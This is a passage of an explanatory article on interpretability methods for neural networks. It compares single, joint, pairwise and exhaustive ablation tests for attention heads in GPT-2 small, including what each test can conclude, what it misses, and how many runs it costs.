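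Deleting all the components at once is a weaker test because it would miss two whose opposing effects cancel. Deleting either one alone changes the output, so the stricter test counts both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example. For every input, someone could invent a piece that produces the model's output on that input by itself, and declare all other pieces unimportant there. Deleting all the others together would then preserve the output, although the pieces are just a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the model computes. These pieces fail the stricter standard, because leaving some of the others in place would change the output.

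An analysis can meet the standard without listing every spare copy. For min(1, a + b), it can call a important and b unimportant, because a alone keeps the output at 1. It can also swap the labels, but it can't call both unimportant. To find redundancy, a researcher still has to check whether a different selection would also have passed.

Testing every combination of thousands of pieces is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues try random combinations and also search for the most harmful ones. In their own model, a long enough search found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal ruins the output. The KL divergence from the original predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320.

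They do not think a perfect score should be the goal, because a long enough search can combine tiny disturbances from components that play no real part in ordinary use. They suggest requiring robustness to the deletions someone might want to make, but have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

### What each test supports and what it costs

The table shows how many runs over a set of prompts each test needs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, not counting controls. The number for a conditional search is based on three known heads, such as the name-movers.

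| Test | Conclusion if there is an effect | What it can miss | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete each head | The output depends on this head while the others are in place | Spare copies and the heads they back up | 144 |
| Restore each head in a damaged run | This head's output is enough to bring back some of the answer | Heads that need each other, dormant backups | 144 |
| Delete known heads, then each other head | This head matters more once the known heads are gone | Backups for heads not yet known | 283 |
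| Delete every pair | The two heads interact if the joint effect differs from the sum | Sets of three or more copies | 10,296 |
| Delete one chosen group | The output depends on something in the group | Which members matter, and whether they are copies | 1 |
| Delete every subset | The heads combine in the way measured | Causes outside the list of heads | 2¹⁴⁴ |

A test that shows no effect supports only a weak conclusion. If neither deleting nor restoring a head has any effect, the head is more likely to be irrelevant than if deletion alone had been tested, but it could still be a dormant backup or one of several heads that only work together. Deleting each pair of heads in turn and finding no interaction rules out pairs of copies, provided that the measure was not already near its maximum or minimum.

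Testing every subset of the chosen heads would show whether they are redundant, but each additional head doubles the number of measurements. Yavuz tested 12 neurons, which took 4,096 measurements per question. Testing 144 heads would take about 2 × 10⁴³, or about 7 × 10²⁹ years at a million runs a second. Mueller suggests a greedy search over combinations as a compromise. Chen and colleagues pair removal with restoration, which only about doubles the computation of an ordinary search. Even testing every subset would describe the heads only for one set of prompts and one way of replacing their outputs, since the same replacement value can change an output by a different amount on each prompt.
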